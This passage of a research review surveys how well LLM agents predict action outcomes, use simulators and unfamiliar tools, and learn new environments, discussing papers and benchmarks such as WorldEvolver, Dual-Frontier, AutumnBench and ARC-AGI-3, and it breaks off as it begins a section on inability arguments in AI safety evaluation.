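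Some of what the household model learned has little to do with the effects of actions. When prompted to predict the result of going to a countertop, it listed a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. This counts as next-state prediction, but the useful thing the model learned is where people keep cutlery.

### Predicting the result of a tool call

Training in reasoning made a small model invent more tools, but *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) found that training in prediction had the opposite effect. The paper trained a small model both to write function calls and to predict what the environment would return. Adding the prediction examples raised overall success on version 2 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from 66.5% to 73.9%. The largest improvement was on requests that no available function could satisfy, from 58.1%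 to 76.3%. The model also improved on the largest group of ordinary calls, from 70.3% to 72.9%, so greater reluctance to call functions doesn't explain the whole gain. Including prediction in a later RL stage raised success from 82.0% to 86.7%.

The test scored only whether the model correctly predicted that the benchmark's checker would accept a call ("pass") or reject it ("error"). The model got 93.6% of these predictions right, while only about 73% of its own calls succeeded. But judging a call is easier than writing one, and most calls in the prediction test were failures, so a model that always answered "error" would have scored 71%. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the model has a good world model and a weaker policy.

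Guo and colleagues then had the trained model write several calls, predict which was most likely to pass, and submit that one. Its success rate rose from 84.3% with one candidate to 88.4% with 64, although it tested none of them in the environment before choosing. A booking agent could use the same method to choose a payment call, since it should pay only once.

### When foresight makes an agent worse

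Developers can attach a separate world model to an agent instead of retraining the agent. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the agent drafts an action, reads a prediction of what would follow, and then chooses again. The world model, WorldEvolver, stores past transitions and writes rules whenever a prediction turns out wrong. The paper compares WorldEvolver with the earlier designs ITP-I, which simulates future steps, and RAWM-φ, which looks up similar transitions in a fixed library.

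The table shows results for one type of agent running on the model Gemma-4-26B. It gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched recorded sessions and the percentage of tasks the agent completed in at least one of five attempts.

| World model | ALFWorld: predictions | ALFWorld: tasks | SciWorld: predictions | SciWorld: tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 23.9 | – | 44.4 |
| ITP-I | 1.5 | 25.4 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
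| RAWM-φ | 20.1 | 22.4 | 14.9 | 43.3 |
| WorldEvolver | 52.9 | 24.6 | 51.6 | 46.7 |

WorldEvolver got about half its predictions right word for word, but it helped the agent complete only one more task out of 134 in the household environment and two more out of 90 in the laboratory environment. Across two types of agent, two language models and both environments, the two earlier designs did worse than the plain agent in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the worst case, ITP-I cut the success rate of an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini from 50.0% to 30.6%.

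Hiding the less confident predictions helped. With this filter, the Gemma agent in the table completed 26.1% of household tasks and 52.2% of laboratory tasks. The filtered system beat the plain agent in all four comparisons with Gemma. With GPT-5.4-mini, it did so in only two of four, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model already predicts most effects of its actions, so outside predictions help it less.

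In a preliminary test, an agent saw the true next state, a noisy version of it, or no prediction. Compared with having no prediction, its choices matched a reference agent's more often when it saw the true state and less often when it saw the noisy one. Prediction errors therefore seem to cause much of the harm, although the test didn't measure whether the agent would complete more tasks with perfect predictions.

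### Which errors matter

A wrong prediction is harmless unless the agent acts on it. Its expected cost is roughly

P(the agent reaches that state) × P(the error changes its choice) × the loss it can't repair afterwards.

An accuracy score counts every wrong prediction equally, however much it affects the plan. Suppose a booking site has 1,000 combinations of page and button, each booking involves 20 of them, and a world model is right about 990. If the ten errors are scattered at random, about 82% of possible routes avoid them all. If one of the errors is about the "Pay" button, every completed booking runs into it. A world model that is right about only the 20 combinations on one route has an accuracy of 2%, but it could still plan that booking perfectly. It would fail after a detour, like the taxi model that had learned only shortest routes.

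Planning can also make prediction errors more harmful, because an agent looks for the action with the best predicted result. Suppose it considers ten buttons and only one works. The world model always predicts success for the working button, but it also predicts success for each useless one 5% of the time. If the agent chooses at random among the buttons predicted to work, it will choose a useless one about 20% of the time.

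An agent that can correct its mistakes can predict much less accurately and still succeed almost as often. When Zhang and colleagues cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each recorded laboratory session, the share of exact predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. Clearing it before each task lowered the agents' success by only about one percentage point. The two tests aren't quite parallel, since the agent kept its memory across its five attempts at a task. But Zhang and colleagues also point out that a bad forecast hurts only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct after seeing the real result. A household agent that opens the wrong drawer can close it and open another, but a booking agent can't get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A useful test of a booking agent's foresight would therefore give most weight to payments and cancellations.

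### Losing track of the present

An agent that knows exactly what every action does can still predict wrongly if it is mistaken about the present state. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether such mistakes come before planning failures. Their agent keeps a written record of the state, reads it to choose each action, and updates it after seeing the result. Because the environment is simulated, they could compare this record with the true state at every step. The experiment mainly tests how well the agent represents the state, although the title refers to a world model.

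In one environment, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. The researchers varied how many rooms, containers and items it had to track, and how many conditions linked them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle with 5 things to track and none with 20 or more.

Errors accumulating at a constant rate per item wouldn't produce such a steep drop. If each tracked item had the same independent chance of going wrong, the success rate with 20 items would be the success rate with 5 items raised to the fourth power. A perfect score in 100 runs with 5 items is compatible with a true success rate of 97%, which would still give about 89% (0.97⁴) with 20 items. The error rate per item must therefore have risen as the number of items grew, unless the larger puzzles were harder in some other way, such as needing more moves within the same 40-step limit.

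Song and Cai counted the state as lost when the record's average agreement with the truth over several steps fell below one half. They looked at failed runs near the drop in three environments with two models. The agent lost the state before its first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs, typically two steps earlier. Both happened at the same step in most of the others, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%.

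This order results partly from the test's design, because the agent chooses its actions by reading the record. The test also counts only invalid actions, so the agent could have been making legal but pointless moves long before it lost track of the state. To find out whether losing track causes the failure, researchers could correct the record just before the first invalid action and see whether the agent recovers. It might not, since the models in Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi test still got stuck in loops even though the environment returned the true state after every move.

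## Can agents use a simulator or an unfamiliar tool when given one?

An agent with an exact simulator doesn't need to predict anything itself, so its remaining failures must come from elsewhere, such as how it uses the predictions. In the interactive tasks of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), the simulator was a copy of the real environment. The agent could try a move in the copy, look at images of the result, and then decide what to do in the real environment, which hadn't changed. For example, a booking agent with such a tool could press "Pay" twice on a copy of the travel site and see the second charge without spending any money.

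### Hidden, optional and forced simulation

The researchers compared three modes that differed in the agent's instructions. In the hidden mode, the agent doesn't know about the simulator. In the optional mode, the instructions explain the simulator, show an example call and let the agent decide whether to use it. In the forced mode, the instructions tell the agent to simulate its actions before carrying them out.

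The tasks included two puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban. In Navigation, the agent walks through simulated rooms to find an object, and in PrimitiveSkill it moves blocks with a robot arm. All nine models accept images, and each attempted 684 episodes per mode. The table shows average success rates as percentages. The last column shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent called the optional simulator at least once.

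| Model | Hidden | Optional | Forced | Episodes with a call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 99.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

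With the optional simulator, six models did worse and only the two GPT-5 models did better. Their gains may be due to chance. GPT-5 succeeded in about 64 episodes that it had failed in the hidden mode, but failed in about 58 where it had succeeded. Maverick's loss is less likely to be due to chance, since it gained about 79 episodes and lost about 134.

According to the study's abstract, some agents call the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and performance drops by up to 5%. The 1% figure comes from a separate set of tests, in which the models answered multiple-choice questions about spatial relationships in pictures and could ask a video generator, Wan2.1, to show what a change would look like. GPT-5 never called it, and five other models called it for about 1% of questions or fewer. Their accuracy hardly changed. The 5% figure understates the losses on the interactive tasks, where Maverick's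 average dropped by 8 points in the optional mode and GPT-5-mini's by 25 in the forced mode.

### When to simulate, what the result means and what to do next

Qian and colleagues attribute the failures to three weaknesses. Agents are poor at deciding when to simulate and what to ask for. They also misread the results, especially in the picture tests, where a vague request produces an ambiguous video that misleads the model. Finally, they don't use the predictions to make progress. On the interactive tasks, they often kept replanning or repeating the same actions. Qian and colleagues estimate in the abstract that agents misuse about 15% of the predictions.

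Agents also tended to simulate only the option they already favoured. If a model wrongly infers that a chair moved left, it may request a video of the chair moving left and treat the video as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and choosing the one that best matches the picture.

To find these causes, the researchers read 60 cases in which a model's success differed between modes and drew up categories of explanation. GPT-4o then labelled all such cases, and its main label matched the human one in 49 of the 60. But a change in the outcome doesn't show that the simulator caused it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in one of 300 Navigation episodes, yet its outcome changed in 31% of them. Some of GPT-5's answers to the picture questions also changed from wrong to right, and others from right to wrong, although it never called the video generator. The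 longer instructions or variation between runs must have caused these changes, so some labels may wrongly attribute changes to the simulator.

A simpler problem with the forced mode is that every simulation used one of the 15 turns allowed in each episode. In Navigation, GPT-4o-mini averaged 13.9 simulations in 14.7 turns, which left it less than one turn, on average, to move. Its 5% success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it understood the predictions. The turn limit may also help explain why agents that made more calls succeeded less often. The difficulty of the episodes may have contributed too, since a struggling agent has more reason to call the simulator.

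### Unfamiliar interface or sensible refusal

The instructions probably discouraged the agents from relying on the simulator by describing its output as "predictive, not authoritative", even though it was exact on the interactive tasks. Each call could also simulate at most three moves from the current position, which is too few to foresee many of the traps in Sokoban.

A simulator of this kind may also fail to provide the information an agent needs. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent sometimes needs help working out the present state, while most world models for language agents only predict what an action would do. For example, a booking agent that can't tell whether its payment went through needs to find that out before predicting what pressing the button again would do.

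Choosing not to simulate can also be right. *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator that showed scenes from new viewpoints on SAT, one of the picture tests that Qian and colleagues used. The simulator was unnecessary for 54% of questions and helped with only 14%. Calling it every time raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.6% but took about 30 times as long. Using it only when it led to the right answer would have given 75.3%, although a model can't choose that well without already knowing the answers.

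Good judgement is a less plausible explanation for how agents used the simulator on the interactive tasks. A wrong step in Navigation is easy to reverse, so the agent can simply try it and see what happens. Mistakes in FrozenLake and Sokoban often can't be undone, so foresight should be most valuable there. GPT-5's success did rise with the simulator, from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, though with only 64 episodes of each. But GPT-5 called the simulator most often in Navigation, in 34% of episodes, compared with 20% in FrozenLake and 14% in Sokoban. It also failed most of the Sokoban puzzles, so it can't have skipped the simulator because it didn't need help.

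### Training the decision to simulate

Few models have practised calling a simulator, and training can improve how they do it. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether to request new views of a scene and which movements to simulate. A separate model then answered the question. Without simulation, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. After a simulation of *n* movements, it was 1 − 0.1*n* for a correct answer and −0.1*n* for a wrong one.

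Suppose the answering model is right with probability *p* without a simulation and *q* after one with two movements. Its average reward is 1.5*p* − 0.5 if it skips the simulation and *q* − 0.2 if it runs it, so simulating gives a higher average reward when *q* is greater than 1.5*p* − 0.3. This never happens if *p* is 0.9, but if *p* is 0.6, it happens whenever simulating raises accuracy at all. The reward therefore trains the model to answer easy questions without simulating and to simulate when it is unsure.

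Accuracy on SAT rose from 61.3% to 69.3%, a difference of about 12 of the 150 questions. The test is small, but the researchers didn't change the simulator or the answering model, so any real gain must come from better choices about when and what to simulate. The trained model also made 3.0 calls per question, up from 1.8.

In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained an agent to operate a phone. While reasoning, the agent can call a world model to draw the screen that would follow a tap. Before training, it completed 22.4% of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark without the world model and 28.7% with it. After training, it completed 39.8%. Some of the gain from training may come from practice with phone tasks, because the world model also replaced a real phone during training. Calls per attempt fell from about 4 to 1.8 over training, partly because successful attempts earned more reward if they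 used fewer calls than average. Whether more or fewer calls indicate better judgement can therefore depend on the setting.

Developers can also build the simulator into the harness, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to use it. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the harness runs a draft plan through a world model, and the agent revises the plan before making any real tool calls. Chu and colleagues report that, on more than twenty tasks, this made tool calls succeed more often and made their arguments more accurate.

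### Finding a tool that nobody has explained

The agents in these studies knew what the simulator was for, but *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents discover a useful tool that nobody told them about. In its game, an agent has to open several locked doors within a limited number of actions. Examining a door produces a random key and a fragment of some object. The agent can keep examining doors until it has all the keys, or combine the right two fragments into a machine that produces the key for any door. The instructions say that objects can be combined but not that the machine exists, and random letters replace the objects' names so that prior knowledge doesn't help.

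The study divides success with the machine into three probabilities. Curiosity, *C*, is the chance that the agent collects the right fragments. Recognition, *R*, is the chance that it builds the machine once it has them. Efficiency, *E*, is the chance that it wins once it has built the machine. If *G* is the chance of winning without the machine, the overall success rate is

*S* = *C* × *R* × *E* + *G*.

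An agent with *C* and *E* of 0.9 but *R* of 0.2 would win 16% of games by using the machine. If it won another 60% without the machine, its 76% total would not show how rarely it discovered the machine.

With ten doors, collecting keys at random takes about 39 actions on average, and the limit is 47. If there are only two kinds of fragment, a player who knows about the machine needs about 24. Trying to combine two objects takes one action, so even an agent that doesn't know what the combination will produce can test it without using much of the limit.

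Of the three measures, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with model size, but recognition fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5-27B less often than Qwen3.5-4B, although larger models generally won more games. Each model played only 180 games. Anthropic doesn't publish model sizes, so the Claude models can only be ranked by size.

A second test gave models a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. The setup assumed that one tool would return the answer and the others nothing useful, but every call returned "no result", and the researchers then counted each tool in turn as the working one. Recognition here is therefore roughly the share of tools that a model tried. In the Qwen3.5 family, recognition fell from 0.29 for the 2B model to 0.02 for the 27B model, while overall success rose from 46%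 to 88%.

The 27B model had little need for the tools, because it solved 157 of 180 problems by hand. Its recognition rose to 0.60 when the instructions said that exactly one tool worked, so it had been able to search for the tool all along. Qwen3-32B also rarely tried the tools, with a recognition of 0.06, but it solved none of the problems by hand. The same hint raised its recognition to 0.85. Its low tool use without the hint looks more like overconfidence than good judgement, though the researchers had switched off its thinking mode, which might have changed its decision.

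The game also produces a crossover, with a smaller model leading on recognition and a larger one on overall success. This doesn't establish that the two scores reflect separate abilities, because being better at solving a problem directly can make a model less likely to look for a tool. Inferring separate abilities from a crossover doesn't work when more of an ability can lower a score.

### When to trust a world model

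Qian and colleagues could rule out wrong predictions as a cause of failure on their interactive tasks because the simulator was exact. With a learned world model, it may be impossible to tell from an agent's record of failures whether the agent or the model was responsible. In *Dual-Frontier*, a paper under review, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that can only look back at what happened.

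Suppose a booking agent pays 430 dollars for a flight that was available for 380 on a page it never opened, because its world model wrongly predicted that every page would offer the same price. An accurate world model would have saved the 50 dollars if the cheaper fare was on the "Deals" page, which the agent always checks in simulation, but not if it was on the "Partners" page, which the agent never considers. The log is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the agent's share of the loss must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 25 dollars on average, however many identical bookings the log contains. Opening both pages would show where the cheaper fare was.

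Zhu and colleagues therefore ask whether there is enough evidence to trust the world model for a particular decision. Let *S* be the predicted gain from changing the agent's plan, *B* a limit on the world model's error in that comparison, and *ξ* an allowance for error in estimating the predicted gain. The agent changes its plan only if

*S* − *B* − *ξ* > 0.

If the world model predicts a saving of 40 dollars, *B* is 25 and *ξ* is 5, the agent can expect to save at least 10 dollars and should switch. If *B* is 50, it should keep its original plan until it has checked the fare. Whether a world model is accurate enough therefore depends on the decision.

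The researchers can set the limit *B* using past comparisons whose true results are known. In the simplest version, they sort 99 past errors by size and use the 95th smallest as *B*. A new comparison of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of a larger error. In small artificial environments, the rule reduced harmful uses of the world model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests.

They also tested a version of the rule on tool calls. An agent wrote a call, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model trained to predict how environments respond, supplied a revised call with its predicted result. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B completed.

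| Decision rule | Function Calling Leaderboard | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the agent's call | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 |
| Always accept the revision | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| Accept if the world model is confident | 35.1 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

Always trusting the world model sharply lowered scores on the Function Calling Leaderboard, and a confidence threshold, like the filter that Zhang and colleagues used in WorldEvolver, recovered only part of the loss. The 98.6% score on API-Bank seems almost too good. Every rule chose between the original call and the revised one, so both were wrong on at most 1.4% of requests, compared with about 12% if their errors were independent. The two calls must therefore have failed on almost entirely different requests, which is surprising enough that someone should replicate the result.

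The 5% limit is also a share of all requests, including those where the agent keeps its own plan. If the agent followed the world model in only one request out of ten, up to half of those decisions could be harmful without violating the guarantee. A booking agent would need a separate limit for payments, based on past payments with known outcomes. The number of observations needed to certify a gain also grows with the inverse square of the gain, so certifying a saving of $5 takes about 64 times as many as certifying one of $40.

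## Has learning of new environments caught up with problem solving?

An agent often has to work in an environment it has never seen. A booking agent on an unfamiliar travel site, for example, would have to press buttons, watch what changes and work out the site's rules. Chu and colleagues treat this kind of learning as a higher level of world modelling than predicting or simulating what happens next, because the system has to revise its own model when its predictions fail.

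Two benchmarks, WorldTest and ARC-AGI-3, directly test the ability to learn new environments. In early 2026 the best models did badly on both, although they could already solve nearly all the problems in a school mathematics contest.

### Exploring first, answering later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, in which an agent first explores an environment without any goal or reward. The agent can return to the starting state any number of times, and it decides when to stop. It knows what type of question will follow, but not the question itself. The researchers then score only what the agent does in the test, so they can compare people with programs that store their knowledge in different ways.

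Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds in which coloured cells follow hidden rules. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks:

- The agent watches a recorded sequence with part of the grid covered up and chooses what is under the cover from six options.
- The agent acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and has to identify when it changed.
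- The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without being able to start again.

The table shows scores in per cent, with results on the AIME mathematics contest from public leaderboards.

| Model | Covered area | Changed rule | Planning | Overall | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 | 94.2 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 | 88.3 |
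| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 | 91.0 |

The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of attempts at each problem, not the average. The 517 participants made 20 attempts at each problem between them, so five successes are enough for full marks on an all-or-nothing task. If 20 people guessed at random among the six options, they would get full marks on about 23% of the covered-area problems. The models had only one attempt at each problem, so the gap between an average person and Opus 4.6 is probably smaller than 50 points.

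Some of the planning tasks also require little understanding. A program that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps completed 40% of them on average, more than any model except Opus 4.6.

People and models explored differently. People reset every world at least once and often repeated nearly the same actions afterwards, as in a controlled experiment. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. In one world, it concluded that the left arrow moved a blue cell to the right and the other arrows moved it to the left. In the test phase, the cell moved though nobody had pressed anything. In its notes from the exploration phase, Claude never mentioned waiting to see what would happen.

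People hardly had to think of that experiment, because their version kept running while they did nothing. The models' version paused until they chose an action, so part of the difference in exploration may come from the interface.

AutumnBench scores were only loosely related to mathematics scores. Their rank correlation was 0.26 with AIME, compared with 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Qwen3 beat Claude 4 Sonnet by 17 points on AIME but lost to it by 10 on AutumnBench, which a single ability can't explain. However, the 10-point gap is about 13 tasks, and each model attempted each task once. With only six models, the true correlation with AIME could be anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.9.

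### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from the web should help little. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

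For each completed level, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the human baseline. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels the last counts five times as much as the first. An agent that finishes all five with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. One that matches the human baseline on the first three levels but can't finish the fourth scores 40%. The score therefore differs from the share of games an agent can solve.

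Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A game could qualify even if only two of the ten finished it, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person can.

A score that counts actions penalises trial and error. In the 2025 preview competition, a program could take up to 96,000 steps in each game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The winning entry used a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried as many of those as it could. This is a very limited world model, but it was enough to complete 18 levels.

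### Mathematics and games compared

The table compares the best ARC-AGI-3 scores on the official harness with what models could do in mathematics at about the same time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI.

| Date | Best ARC-AGI-3 score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Preview only | About 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 94.2% on AIME 2025 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
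| July 2026 | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) | GPT-5.6 Sol has solved open problems, according to OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The models that followed Opus 4.6 didn't immediately improve on its score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

In March, the same model could solve almost every problem in a mathematics contest and almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3. This is a single dissociation, and the games may simply have been harder than the contest. By September, models still did better at mathematics than at the games on the official harness, but one model had come close to the top of FrontierMath and more than doubled July's best score on the games.

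The scoring rule may make progress look more sudden than it was. ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. Suppose three successive versions of an agent need 6, 3 and 1.5 times as many actions as people. They would score 0%, 11% and 44%, although each new version only halved the number of actions.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol's low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were hard to explain given its mathematical results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the official harness.

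The harness showed the model its earlier moves and replies but discarded its private reasoning after every turn, as the website Noqta explains. The model could see that it had moved a block, but not what idea it had been testing. Once the conversation passed about 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 43 pictures of the grid, and one level of a public game takes about 50 actions.

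OpenAI turned on two settings that it already offered to developers. One retains the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, condenses old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output per game. Much of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore due to the loss of earlier material. But 38.3% is low for a model that could solve open problems in mathematics, especially since the public games are easier than the private ones. The harness doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between Sol's problem solving and its learning of new environments.

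ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on 55 unpublished games. With its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores in per cent for different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
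|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort settings, the difference is 36 to 80 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness.

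Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This is a guess, but a model without private reasoning may reason in its visible reply instead, which this harness preserves. If so, the Standard score depends partly on where a model's reasoning appears.

The Standard figure shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, including how well they take notes, so it is useful to someone choosing a model for their own harness. The adapter figure shows what Astra can do with the memory system OpenAI built for it, which is more relevant to someone using OpenAI's full system.

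Software that supplies memory can make a model look more competent than it is. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation also tested a harness from Duke University that lets a model search its past moves with Python code. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Its example doesn't clearly support this, because neither game was among the three it had given the harness builders to work with.

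The Provider Adapter is different because, according to ARC Prize, it preserves and condenses only reasoning that Astra itself produced. If so, it reveals an ability that the Standard harness partly hid. It also matches the human test more closely, since people remember why they made their last move. But ARC Prize cannot see the preserved reasoning, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of what it contains.

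AutumnBench may also underestimate models, because it too discards their private reasoning after each turn, although it gives them their full history of moves and a scratchpad.

### What Astra learned about the games

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The main difficulty for models was working out the rules of a game. Once a model understands them, it generally uses about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need more exploration than people.

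The comparison counts actions but not the thinking between them. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at a much higher cost. Its run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

On the Standard harness, Astra kept notes on object positions, rules and its plans in its own compact notation. In a separate test with a code sandbox, it wrote programs to model the games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, one program modelled the patrols and another compared the first program's predictions with what happened. The model and its tools together were therefore predicting next states and checking the results. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't acquire a world model.

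### General learning or practice on similar games

The rise could mean that a general ability now extends to a new kind of test, as the deep reading of correlated benchmark scores would predict. The unpublished games are deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation treats two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The official instructions tell the model only that it is playing a game and should try to win, and how to reply. Astra is also near the top of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments.

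On the contingent reading, developers improved models at mathematics and interactive learning separately, by training on both. The foundation warned that developers could generate many games similar to its own and train on them. It believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether deliberately or not. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt didn't mention that code. The test for similar games can't rule out such training for ARC-AGI-3, because it compares the foundation's games with each other and not with developers' training data. The 55 games also pass through the developers' servers during testing, which the foundation considers a small risk of leakage.

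Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation is a poor explanation for the 62.7% score, because that harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Training on similar games would explain it better, although no published evidence shows that OpenAI did this.

The two readings can also overlap. If a model practises on thousands of varied games, it may learn to explore, test ideas and revise them in any environment. That would be a real improvement in learning even if developers aimed for it. Astra's results are strong evidence that a current agent can learn unfamiliar games with fixed rules, but they don't show how it learned to do this or how far the ability extends. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike much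 of the real world.

### Environments that would decide it

Testing Astra on a different kind of environment would help show whether its ability is general or comes from practice on similar games. AutumnBench is a good candidate because some of its worlds behave randomly, it provides no goal during exploration, and its designers have kept some problems private. In twelve of its worlds, no model solved any task. The newest model in its published results is Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. If Astra came close to people on AutumnBench without practising on similar worlds, that would be evidence for a general ability. If it scored about as well as Opus 4.6, even with its private reasoning retained, practice on games like ARC-AGI-3 would be the better explanation for its score on that benchmark.

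Researchers also need to separate learning the rules from using them. *DiG-bench* (2026) does this by comparing a model's progress in games when it is told the rules and when it isn't. Suppose one model wins 90% of games with the rules and 30% without them, while a newer model wins 95% and 85%. Almost all of the improvement without the rules must have come from discovering them, because the older model could already play well once it knew them.

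The format of the games also matters. *DiG-bench* rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than AI systems, as they do in the original games. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from visual and spatial reasoning, although the text versions couldn't reproduce all of the puzzles' logic. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception wasn't the limiting factor because Opus 4.6 could solve some games with the Duke harness. But that harness could also transform the grids with code, so it may have helped with perception too.

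Outside researchers can't easily settle the question with ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation doesn't release the private games for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), whose agents write programs to model each game, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) both use the 25 public games. The team behind Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports a 99.95% score for an agent that wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because anyone can design a system for those games.

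A more informative set of tests would become less like ARC-AGI-3 in stages. Researchers could begin with new games in the same format, then add random events, replace the grid with text, and finally use ordinary software with altered rules, such as a travel site where pressing "Back" confirms the booking. People would take the same tests to show how much harder each stage is. If Astra's advantage disappeared as soon as the format changed, its ability would probably depend on practice with similar games. If the advantage lasted through the final stage, Astra would have learned something much more general about exploring.

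## What this means for evaluating and aligning AI systems

Developers can argue that an AI system is safe to release because it lacks a skill that some harmful task requires. This inability argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the system is trying to do. If a system can be good at some of reasoning, tool use and world modelling without being good at all three, it might excel at two and still be harmless because it is poor at the third, but someone may later supply the missing skill.

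### One weak skill

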